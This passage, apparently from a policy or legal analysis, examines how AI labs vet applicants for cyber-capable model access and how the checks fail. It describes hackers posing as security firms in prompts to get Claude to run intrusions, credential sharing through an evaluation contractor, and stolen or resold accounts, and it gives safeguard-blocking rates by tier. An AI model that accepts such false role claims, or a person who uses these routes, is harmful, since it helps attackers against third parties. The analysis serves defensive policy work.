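The indemnity is useful only if somebody brings a claim against OpenAI. If the dental practice sues OpenAI and wins, the consultant's firm must reimburse OpenAI and pay for its defence. If the practice sues only the consultant, or never discovers which model he used, there is nothing to reimburse. The indemnity protects OpenAI but gives victims no claim of their own.

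Removing the liability cap also doesn't help once a claim exceeds what the customer can pay. Insurance could raise the amount available, but liability policies often exclude obligations a firm takes on only by contract, and the addendum doesn't require customers to carry insurance.

### When a lie to a private company is a crime

Wire fraud, which normally carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, is probably the strongest federal charge for a lie on the form. A prosecutor has to prove a scheme to obtain money or property through a materially false statement sent by phone or internet. An online application meets the internet requirement. A lie is material if it could influence the decision, which is easy to argue when OpenAI grants access based on the answers. It's less obvious that the liar has obtained property.

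In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a theory prosecutors had used for decades, under which depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision is fraud. Louis Ciminelli's construction company had secretly helped to shape the bidding rules for a $750 million development in Buffalo, and then won the work. The Court held that the wire fraud statute protects only traditional property interests, which don't include a right to the information needed to control one's assets. A defence lawyer would argue that OpenAI lost only this sort of control, because it received its normal fee and was deceived only about whom it was serving.

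Two years later, in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court rejected a different defence. A painting contractor had won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia after promising to buy its paint supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed paperwork along for a fee. The contractor did the repairs and argued that Pennsylvania had got what it paid for. The Court upheld the convictions because someone who uses a material lie to obtain money or property can commit fraud without meaning to leave the victim poorer.

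An older case illustrates the combined effect. In *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California threw out the wire fraud convictions of a man who had bought American technology by claiming it would stay in the United States and then shipped it to the Soviet bloc. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the judges didn't think an interest in where the goods ended up counted as property. After *Kousisis*, paying the full price is no longer a good defence if a buyer's aim in lying was to get the goods.

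Model access is harder to classify as property than equipment is, because OpenAI still has the model afterwards. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a video poker licence wasn't Louisiana's property before the state issued it, so concealing the true owners on an application didn't deprive the state of property. A defence lawyer would compare OpenAI's approval to that licence, but Louisiana was regulating gambling, whereas OpenAI sells computing time and software. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument after *Kousisis*, provided the indictment focuses on the service the applicant obtained by lying and not on OpenAI's lost chance to refuse him.

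Even then, the liar must have meant to deceive when he applied. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York overturned a $1.27 billion penalty in a case about the mortgage lender Countrywide. The government had shown that Countrywide sold poor-quality loans in breach of its contracts, but not that it intended to break its promises when it made them.

Computer-misuse law is a weaker fit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who enter permitted parts for a bad reason. An approved Daybreak user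 who breaks the purpose rules is in much the same position, at least with respect to OpenAI's computers.

The law is less settled for a liar who was never entitled to approval, since his credentials worked but he obtained them by deceit. The act's fraud provision also exempts a fraudster who obtained only the use of the computer, if that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year, which would protect many small users. People who borrow logins face more legal risk. In 2016, the appeals court that covers California upheld the conviction of David Nosal after former employees of his old firm used a current employee's password to get back into its database. Anyone who uses a model to break into a stranger's server can also face charges for the break-in itself, and a false statement to OpenAI would then be useful evidence that he knew he had no permission.

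Adding the words "under penalty of perjury" to OpenAI's form wouldn't make it a sworn declaration. Federal perjury law covers oaths that a law authorises someone to administer, and written declarations in matters where federal law requires or permits sworn proof. No such law covers a private company's customer form. California's perjury statute has a similar limit. The warning might frighten some applicants, but lying on the form still wouldn't be perjury. Congress could change that by passing a law, as it did for part of the copyright notices that people send to websites.

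The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishes a knowing and wilful lie about something material with up to five years in prison, even if the liar took no oath. The lie must concern a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government, and an ordinary company's application to OpenAI isn't such a matter. Courts have sometimes applied the law to lies told to private firms, though, for instance where the firm was handling federal money.

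Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, could matter for OpenAI's government programme. Contractors may join only to support an approved government mission, government environment or government-validated infrastructure, and applicants currently start by stating whether their work is for a government body. A contractor who invents a federal mission to get access might fall under section 1001, particularly if an agency relied on the application. A false claim about a state or city mission might not involve a federal matter. The law would apply more clearly if a federal agency reviewed the applicants itself.

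### Liars abroad, under false names or without money

The consultant in Chicago has reason to worry about these laws, because he has a bank account to seize and lives where the FBI can arrest him. If he moves to London, the United States can ask Britain to extradite him for fraud, but prosecutors are unlikely to do so over a false job title unless he did real damage. OpenAI could also ask an English court to enforce an American judgment against him. That would require a second set of proceedings, and OpenAI would have the best chance if he had agreed in advance to American jurisdiction.

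Russia, for example, doesn't extradite its own citizens. American prosecutors can still indict a ransomware gang member there, which may keep him from travelling to countries that would arrest him, and they can sometimes seize his servers or cryptocurrency. If OpenAI sues him, an American court can enter a civil judgment in his absence, but OpenAI has to find assets to collect.

Knowingly using a real person's identification to commit wire fraud is a separate federal crime, aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years to the sentence for the fraud. The law doesn't cover a wholly invented identity. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where the misuse of identity is central to the crime, as it would be for someone who passed OpenAI's check with a stolen passport. The longer sentence does little to deter an impostor who expects to stay unidentified.

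A student with no money who lies under his real name can't pay an indemnity, but the fraud statutes may still deter him. A company set up just to apply can be fined or sued into bankruptcy with little effect on its owners, unless a court holds them personally responsible. Asking who owns and controls a new company would protect OpenAI more than the company's uncapped indemnity.

### Whether OpenAI would pay for a careless approval

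The indemnity is useful only if third parties might have a claim against OpenAI, and it is uncertain how often they would. A victim would most likely sue for negligence and argue that OpenAI should have checked the attacker more carefully before loosening the safeguards. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. Many states also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are most of what a hacked business suffers. The case would be stronger if an attack on a hospital delayed treatment and a patient died.

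Victims might also rely on the doctrine of negligent entrustment, which covers people who hand something dangerous to someone they should know will misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed such a claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill in the purchase form for him. The man then shot his former girlfriend. His signature on the form didn't protect the shop, so an applicant's ticked box wouldn't necessarily protect a laboratory that ignored obvious warning signs. However, the doctrine developed around objects like cars and guns, and a court might not extend it to an online service.

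A claim that OpenAI knowingly helped the attacker would be much harder to sustain. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State group's accounts. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. OpenAI does more for a Daybreak customer, because it considers an individual application and then loosens the safeguards. But if the applicant deceived OpenAI, it still didn't know what he was planning.

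If liability is this uncertain, it gives OpenAI only a weak reason to spend money on checks. To use invented figures, suppose a closer check costs $200 per applicant and cuts the chance of admitting a serious attacker from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000, and that such an attacker does $20 million of damage. Each check then prevents $3,000 of expected damage, which makes it well worth doing for the public. But if courts would make OpenAI pay only 2% of the damage, the check saves the company just $60 in expected liability. On these figures, liability alone would justify the check only if OpenAI expected to pay more than about 6.7% of the damage.

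The indemnity further reduces OpenAI's share when the customer can pay, but it doesn't help when the customer is a shell company. If courts hold OpenAI liable at all, it therefore has more to lose by approving a shell company than by approving a large bank, which sensibly gives it more reason to check the shell company carefully. OpenAI also has reason to check applicants even without the threat of lawsuits, because a notorious attack by an approved user would embarrass the company and could bring in regulators.

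Checking applicants can create liability as well as reduce it. If a reviewer notes that an applicant's company looks fake, a manager approves it anyway, and the applicant then harms someone, the victim's lawyers will want to use that note as evidence. A laboratory that never checked would have no such note, although a jury may think that not checking was careless too. Legislators could protect laboratories that carry out a specified set of checks, but laboratories might then do only those checks.

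Sanctions law gives OpenAI a firmer reason to know its customers. The US Treasury can impose civil fines on an American company for serving a sanctioned person, even if the company didn't know who the person was, and it considers the quality of the company's checks when setting the amount. The addendum also lists helping sanctioned entities as a form of cyber abuse. But the fine depends on who the customer is rather than what they plan to do with the model, so it mainly encourages OpenAI to improve its identity checks, which are already what it does best.

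## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and the evidence it checks

Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the evidence it accepts from security professionals, so it is fairly easy to see which of their claims Anthropic can check. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the current version of the programme, dated 6 October, merges Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos to organisations securing critical software, with an older programme that loosened the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security teams. The merged programme has three tiers and covers the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

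| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
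| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

As with OpenAI's tiers, a single step up in access unlocks most of the dangerous capability. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from running Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. On this test, then, someone who lied to get Defense Access would get limited help with running an attack, and far less than they would with Red Team Access.

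Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though people can mostly avoid this rule by not stating their intent. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that software still blocks actions in Red Team Access that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

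### Checked, attested and enforced

Anthropic can check some of its requirements against a document or a public register. It accepts others on the applicant's word and enforces the rest through software.

| How Anthropic establishes it | Requirement | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Document or register | Government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie | Everyone |
| | Legal name, address and business registration number | Organisations |
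| | One of: a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, authority to issue CVE numbers | Testing firms seeking Red Team Access |
| | A year-old business registration, public information about services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference | Smaller testing firms without any of those |
| | One of: an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, the security section of an annual report, a year-old paid bug bounty | Companies' own red teams |
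| | Testers' certificates, public work or a redacted test report | Companies' and governments' own red teams |
| Applicant's word | What the applicant does and how they will use Claude | Everyone |
| | Advance authorisation for each test | Companies' and governments' own red teams |
| | Multi-factor authentication | Organisations |
| | Background checks, company-controlled devices, company-domain accounts, limits on outgoing network traffic | Red Team and Specialized Access |
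| | Single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices | Specialized Access |
| Software | Expiry or removal of API keys | Users of the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers |
| | Maximum number of users | Red Team and Specialized Access |
| | Access only in workspaces an administrator has chosen | Users of the Claude Console |
| | Storage of the customer's traffic | Everyone without an exemption |

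In the table, a CVE is a numbered public record of a software flaw, and it often credits whoever found the flaw. CREST accredits firms that test security, and FIRST is an international association of incident-response teams. Outside auditors issue ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports after examining how a company protects information.

Most of the controls that Anthropic takes on trust concern how well a customer guards its access. An outside auditor may already have examined some of them, since ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits commonly cover staff screening and login controls. A bank's red team that submits a SOC 2 report therefore gives Anthropic some evidence beyond its own word. Joan Pike's firm could qualify without any audit by showing its registration, its website, two testers' certificates and a redacted contract. Anthropic would then have only the word of Pike's director about the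 firm's background checks.

An applicant's description of its work is also hard to check, but Anthropic uses it to set the limits of the access. In September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one successful company, limited the looser safeguards to "the use cases you described in your submission". Anthropic also warned of ongoing monitoring and reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval. If Pike's firm writes that it tests web applications and then spends a week attacking industrial controllers, a reviewer can see the mismatch without knowing the firm's intent. An applicant who anticipates this will describe the work as broadly as possible, so the method works only if reviewers reject vague descriptions.

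### From promised controls to enforced ones

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing promises with enforcement in its handling of API keys. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use the account. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but it also enforces limits in the Console. A Defense workspace accepts only keys that expire within a week, and Red Team and Specialized workspaces stay inactive until an administrator turns keys off.

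From 15 December, Defense Access, too, will stop allowing long-lived keys, and it will require phishing-resistant login checks such as hardware keys. Anthropic recommends that customers switch their programs to Workload Identity Federation. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the customer's program first gets a signed token from an identity system the customer already runs, such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. Anthropic checks that token against rules the customer has set, then issues its own token, which expires in minutes, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. This hardly affects an employee who wants to misuse the access from inside the firm, because the firm's systems will keep issuing him new tokens.

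The limit on users is similar. If a Red Team customer goes over 75 seats in the Console, including those taken up by the organisation's administrators, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. The customer may add only members of the team named in its application, but the software counts users without checking their roles, so Anthropic still has to trust the customer to follow that rule.

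Anthropic also requires customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider to prove that they administer their cloud account by running a command that only an administrator can run. A forged letter from the IT department would not pass this check. But it shows only that the customer controls the account, and a criminal could pass it by opening his own.

Anthropic can't easily enforce the remaining promises. No setting in the Console shows whether an employer checked a tester's background or whether a server's owner agreed to a test. Anthropic could ask a random sample of customers for evidence of both each year, much as the Danish tax authority audited a random sample of filers. The possibility of a check would presumably make the other customers more careful.

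### Who escapes the data rule

Anthropic requires data retention in the programme so that it can watch for misuse. However, organisations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention.

On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, only customers exempt from data retention can currently use the programme. This is because the programme normally requires that Anthropic's staff be able to review automated warnings, which Bedrock doesn't yet allow. Anthropic presumably trusts these exempt organisations more than most, and automatic blocking works without stored records. But if one of their employees turns dishonest, investigators will have far less evidence.

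Anthropic is preparing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control. That would address a bank's concern about sending details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. How useful the arrangement is for an investigation will depend on whether Anthropic can access the records quickly and whether the customer can delete them first.

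### Why a link is better than a screenshot

Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or an issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anyone can change the name on a certificate page in their browser and take a screenshot in about a minute, but getting a false entry into CREST's directory would require fooling CREST or breaking into its website. A reviewer can also recheck a live page a year later to see whether the accreditation has lapsed.

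The same reasoning applies to identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the original physical ID, not a photocopy, scan or screenshot. Anthropic also wants the name on the other evidence to match the person or organisation it is verifying, because an applicant could otherwise submit a stranger's genuine certificate.

A long public record is harder still to fake, because an impostor could copy someone's articles but could hardly have published them for years under his own name. Sebastian van de Meer, a German who looks for security flaws and has kept a technical blog since 2003, applied under the older rules in September. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), he describes showing his ID, answering questions about his work and offering the blog and his public profiles as evidence. He thinks the restrictions are right, even though they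 had interrupted a session in which he intended nothing offensive.

Most of this evidence, however, shows skill, not honesty. An offensive security certificate shows that its holder can break into computers, which skilled criminals can also do. It still offers some protection against dishonest applicants, because they have to spend months earning it and then risk losing it under their real name.

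A CVE credit may be the weakest proof on the list. A testing firm needs only one of the listed proofs in its own name, and a recent CVE credit counts, so a new company could apparently qualify by reporting a single flaw. Anthropic does say that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Finding flaws has also become much easier. Anthropic says Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 of them between April and July, and its ordinary models will look for vulnerabilities in a user's own source code. A credit that once took weeks of expert work may soon take an afternoon, so reviewers should look at what the flaw was and how the firm handled it.

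### Specialized Access and the US government

Specialized Access is for teams with permission to attack systems such as flight controls, power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that permission and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government vet each member together, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Existing Glasswing members move into the tier without having to seek approval again for current models.

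The government was already involved in deciding who could use these models. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had cleared Claude Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" after a dispute about national security. The German broadcaster DW noted at the time that the administration hadn't said how or on what grounds it would vet organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

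A lie on a Specialized application might be a crime under section 1001, the federal false-statements law, but the same lie to get Defense Access probably wouldn't be. The law doesn't require the liar to have dealt with an official. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a new employee of a defence contractor concealed a fraud conviction on a security form that he gave to his employer. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove he knew the matter was federal. A false claim of permission to test a power grid, on a form that Anthropic passes to an agency, looks similar.

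The difference is that the Defense Department decided whether Yermian got his clearance. If an agency can refuse a Specialized applicant, a prosecutor has a good argument that the application is a federal matter. If the agency only advises Anthropic, a defence lawyer could argue that a private company made the decision. Anthropic's guide for applicants mentions the US government without naming an agency or describing its powers. A notice on the form saying that a named agency will rely on the answers would strengthen a prosecution and might deter some liars.

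### How many liars a good check lets in

Even an accurate check makes a lot of mistakes when nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them (1%) are dishonest. If the check stops 90% of the dishonest applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, it stops 90 dishonest people and rejects 495 honest ones. These figures are invented because Anthropic hasn't published its own.

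The check rejects 90 of the 100 dishonest applicants and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Dishonest people make up about one in 940 approved users, compared with one in 100 applicants. But about 85% of the people rejected were honest, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone was lying.

Now add monitoring that catches 60% of the remaining dishonest users before they do serious harm and wrongly suspends 1% of the honest ones.

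| | Dishonest people with access | Honest people with access | Honest people rejected or suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone got in | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| After the check | 10 | 9,405 | 495 |
| After monitoring | 4 | 9,311 | 589 |

Monitoring removes six more dishonest users but also suspends 94 honest ones. Only 6% of the suspended accounts belong to dishonest users, so it matters that a person reviews each warning before the customer loses a tool in the middle of a job. If reviewers can quickly clear most of the 94, monitoring reduces the number of dishonest users from ten to four with little disruption to honest users. Making the original check strict enough to do the same would probably mean rejecting many more honest applicants, who would have no record of use to support their case.

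The 60% may be too high. The ten who passed the check are likely to be better liars than the 90 who failed, and they may be more careful afterwards. If monitoring caught only 30% of them, seven would remain.

Second attempts also change the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. If everyone rejected applied once more and the check had the same error rates, the number of honest people turned away would fall from 495 to about 25, but the number of dishonest people admitted would rise from 10 to 19. In practice, the two attempts aren't independent, because Anthropic can compare the applications. Honest applicants usually add a missing certificate, whereas a sudden change of profession should make a reviewer suspicious.

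In the summer, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said that the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and offered an appeal form.

The harm that the remaining dishonest users could do depends on their tier. Safeguards would still block most attacks by four dishonest users with Defense Access, but few by four with Red Team Access. Anthropic therefore has reason to tolerate more wrong rejections in the Red Team tier, and the honest people it rejects there will mostly be those with little paperwork.

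### Independent researchers, small firms and poorer countries

An established testing company may already hold everything on Anthropic's list, while Pike's firm might have to pay to get it. The OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, costs well over $1,000 with its training course, which could be several months' pay for a junior tester in Dhaka. FIRST expects existing members to sponsor a new team, so a firm with no contacts in the association would have to find sponsors there. Two of the accreditations Anthropic names, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British and American government schemes.

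Small firms that work for clients also have to apply twice. Approval normally covers only security work on the applicant's own systems. Pike's firm would first have to join the programme and then register its testing as a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. A named company officer has to sign off. This is slow, but it gives her firm a legitimate way to get access, which OpenAI's main programme doesn't. Her clients can't lend her their access instead, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply for their own.

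Better evidence can't help some applicants. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic may therefore reject an honest firm because its government can force companies to hand over their tools. The concern is reasonable, since an honest employee can't necessarily refuse an order from the police, but hospitals in that country also need security testers.

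Rejection also has commercial consequences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power in the industry, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A firm with Red Team Access can offer faster tests than an equally honest rival without it. When Anthropic suspended models in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that blunt restrictions can slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds. A rejected tester might, for example, download a model that nobody monitors.

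Anthropic would reply that individuals can still get Defense Access, including the Mythos models. They need a paid plan, a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approval can come sooner. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes how its author was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon under the earlier version of the programme. Ordinary secure programming doesn't require approval. For a researcher who mostly analyses malware or confirms reported flaws, Defense Access may be enough, though Mythos is fairly expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, so a project that used 20 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $200 at those rates.

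The reply is weaker for people who need to write exploits. In September, the portal offered van de Meer's private account "Basic Pentesting, Red Teaming, Bug Bounty use cases". Since October, penetration testing and exploit development have required Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. Members who joined earlier keep their existing access to older models, while a newcomer working alone gets better models but may do less with them. Software companies often ignore a reported flaw until somebody shows that it can be exploited, so the restriction affects people who report flaws without pay. An independent researcher's best option may be to register a company, report a flaw in the company's name and apply for Red Team Access as a testing firm.

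## Access obtained through false claims, contractors and resold accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group using Claude to break into organisations' systems, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers picked the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

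The hackers told Claude in their prompts that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic describes no signed application and no staff member who approved one, so the campaign didn't test an attestation. It is better evidence that a claim about role and purpose is worth little when making it takes no effort and carries no risk.

A form might have helped by making the hackers name a firm. A reviewer can look up a named company and phone it, but can't check the claim "I work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm". A government can set up a front company or use a real one's name, though that takes longer than typing a false claim. Signing the form would probably have done little to deter state operators.

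A claim about the user's job in a chatbot message also gives the AI company less to enforce, because the user hasn't given the company a warranty that it's true. Lying in the message might still be a crime in some places. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no human reads them, but a prosecutor must show that the liar meant to gain money or property or cause someone to lose it. It would usually be simpler to charge hackers with the break-in itself.

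### False roles and real ones

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the case most like the 2025 campaign, a user in China posed as a US defence manufacturer while drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the Chinese navy. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user made the false claim to Claude or when opening the account, and it mentions no signed application.

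The user's claims about identity and role were false and fairly easy to check. An American defence manufacturer has a registered address and usually has customers who will confirm that it exists. If Anthropic had asked for evidence, the user would have had to impersonate a real company or drop the claim.

Other people in the same report could have passed a role check honestly. One group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two members were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also infiltrated and extorted.

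A reviewer would normally count a paid bounty in an applicant's favour. If the claim is true, this person's payments and skill were real, and they would have lied only about their purpose. An attestation would at least have connected the bounty income to a name, but it probably wouldn't have stopped someone who was already taking money from the same companies in two ways.

Operators working for Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location when they registered with Anthropic, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic used those disclosures to trace the accounts. Signed answers to the company's questions would make such disclosures more useful, because an investigator could compare what a user told the model with what they had earlier told the company.

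### Mythos Preview in a private forum

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would limit the model to selected companies. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg had also seen screenshots and a live demonstration.

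One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. Bloomberg's source said the group had been using Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

The contractor's promise to guard its access failed. The contractor may have told the truth about who it was, what it did and why it needed the model, and may have meant to keep outsiders out. A warranty that its answers were correct could have been accurate when it signed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* identified the weakness as Anthropic's reliance on vendor environments rather than technical controls.

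A personal attestation might have helped somewhat more here than against the state-sponsored hackers. The contractor's employee was identifiable and had a job to lose, and the group seems to have wanted the pleasure of trying a restricted model, which is a modest gain. A specific promise, such as "I will not let anyone outside the evaluation team use this model", might have made the employee hesitate. However, the employee had presumably already signed a confidentiality agreement, and another signature may not have changed much. The other forum members had probably promised Anthropic nothing.

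David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

His argument is easy to put into numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

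1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000 ≈ 92%

An attestation that made everyone twice as careful would reduce the chance of a leak only to about 71%, while cutting the number of people to 500, with no change in care, would reduce it to about 22%. The seat limits that Anthropic now sets for its two higher cybersecurity tiers therefore probably reduce the risk of leaks more than a stricter attestation would, at least while the number of approved organisations stays small.

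Lindner also thought that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, and at least one determined group failed to get in. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking criminals who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. They stole other companies' access credentials but never reached the model.

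Anthropic said in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, and that it had no sign that the activity had spread further or affected its own systems. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, described the investigation as ongoing and the full scope as unclear. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced how the investigation ended, and its September report on misuse doesn't cover the incident, so it is hard to know whether anyone lost a job or a contract over it, or whether the company had noticed the extra users before journalists asked.

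### When the account holder is no longer the user

The forum members apparently got in through someone they knew, but strangers can buy access. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering AI accounts at discounts of 70 to 90%. Kirk works for Okta, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity-security products. But his figures are fairly specific, and Anthropic describes a similar market.

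Much of the resold access is stolen. Kirk examined one collection of data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It included thousands of working session tokens, which keep a user logged in, for AI companies and other technology providers. One software architect was billed $25,000 for usage he hadn't authorised, and an organisation lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

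In these cases, everything the customer said when signing up may still be true. If a thief takes over Joan Pike's account, the laboratory verified Pike correctly but is now serving someone else. She can't prevent this by making a stronger promise to be careful. A hardware key protects her login, but it doesn't necessarily protect a session that is already open.

A stolen key gives the thief free computing and hides the thief's identity. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In the account records, the traffic appeared to come from the customers whose keys had been stolen, so investigators may start with an innocent firm.

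A thief can gain access even when a real person completes the identity check. The criminals who wanted the unreleased Claude model also had victims complete genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions. Those services had checked the right person and the right document. The sale of verified bank accounts creates much the same problem.

Other sellers open accounts themselves and share them among many customers. Kirk found that a reseller called Poison Claude had nearly 900 active users, whom it served partly with promotional credits it had collected. Anthropic found an account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them, a virologist, used it to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The name on the account gave no information about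 this customer.

A signed promise not to sell or lend an account might deter someone who registered under their own name from selling it, but not a reseller who registers under invented names. Anthropic's systems can require an identity check when they detect signs of resale, and they ban accounts that fail. This should expose the invented names, but a reseller can pay a student to hold up a passport, and the student may well pass the check.

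Buyers of resold access take a risk too. Anthropic found one reseller that advertised cheap Claude access, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

Neither Kirk nor Anthropic describes anyone successfully reselling a place in an access tier. Most of the accounts in these cases gave access to models that anyone in a supported country could buy. But Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. A place in a tier should fetch a higher price than an ordinary account, so holders will be more tempted to sell.

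### Bans, referrals and lawsuits

The usual penalty in Anthropic's reports is a ban, often followed by a referral to the authorities or a warning to other companies.

| Case | What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored campaign of 2025 | Banned accounts over ten days; told the authorities and, where appropriate, affected organisations | Not reported |
| Supposed US defence manufacturer | Banned the account | Anthropic couldn't identify the organisation behind it |
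| Platform serving virologists in blocked regions | Banned accounts; helped take down its network; told governments and other laboratories | The operator was back within days |
| Accounts attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company | Banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts | The traffic quickly moved to a second group |

A ban works well against someone who can't easily get another account. Pike's firm would lose a tool it needs and would have to explain itself if it applied again under the same registration number. A ban inconvenienced the operator of the virology platform for only a few days. Identity checks make bans more effective by making each new account harder to open. This may be a more practical reason to verify applicants than the prospect of suing them.

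Alibaba is an unusual case because it is a large company, listed in New York, from which a plaintiff could collect damages. Anthropic accuses it of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models, and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. If Alibaba had signed an attestation in its own name, a lawsuit might be worthwhile. But the accounts used false identities, so Anthropic would first have to prove in court who was behind them, and its stated "high confidence" may not be enough for a judge.

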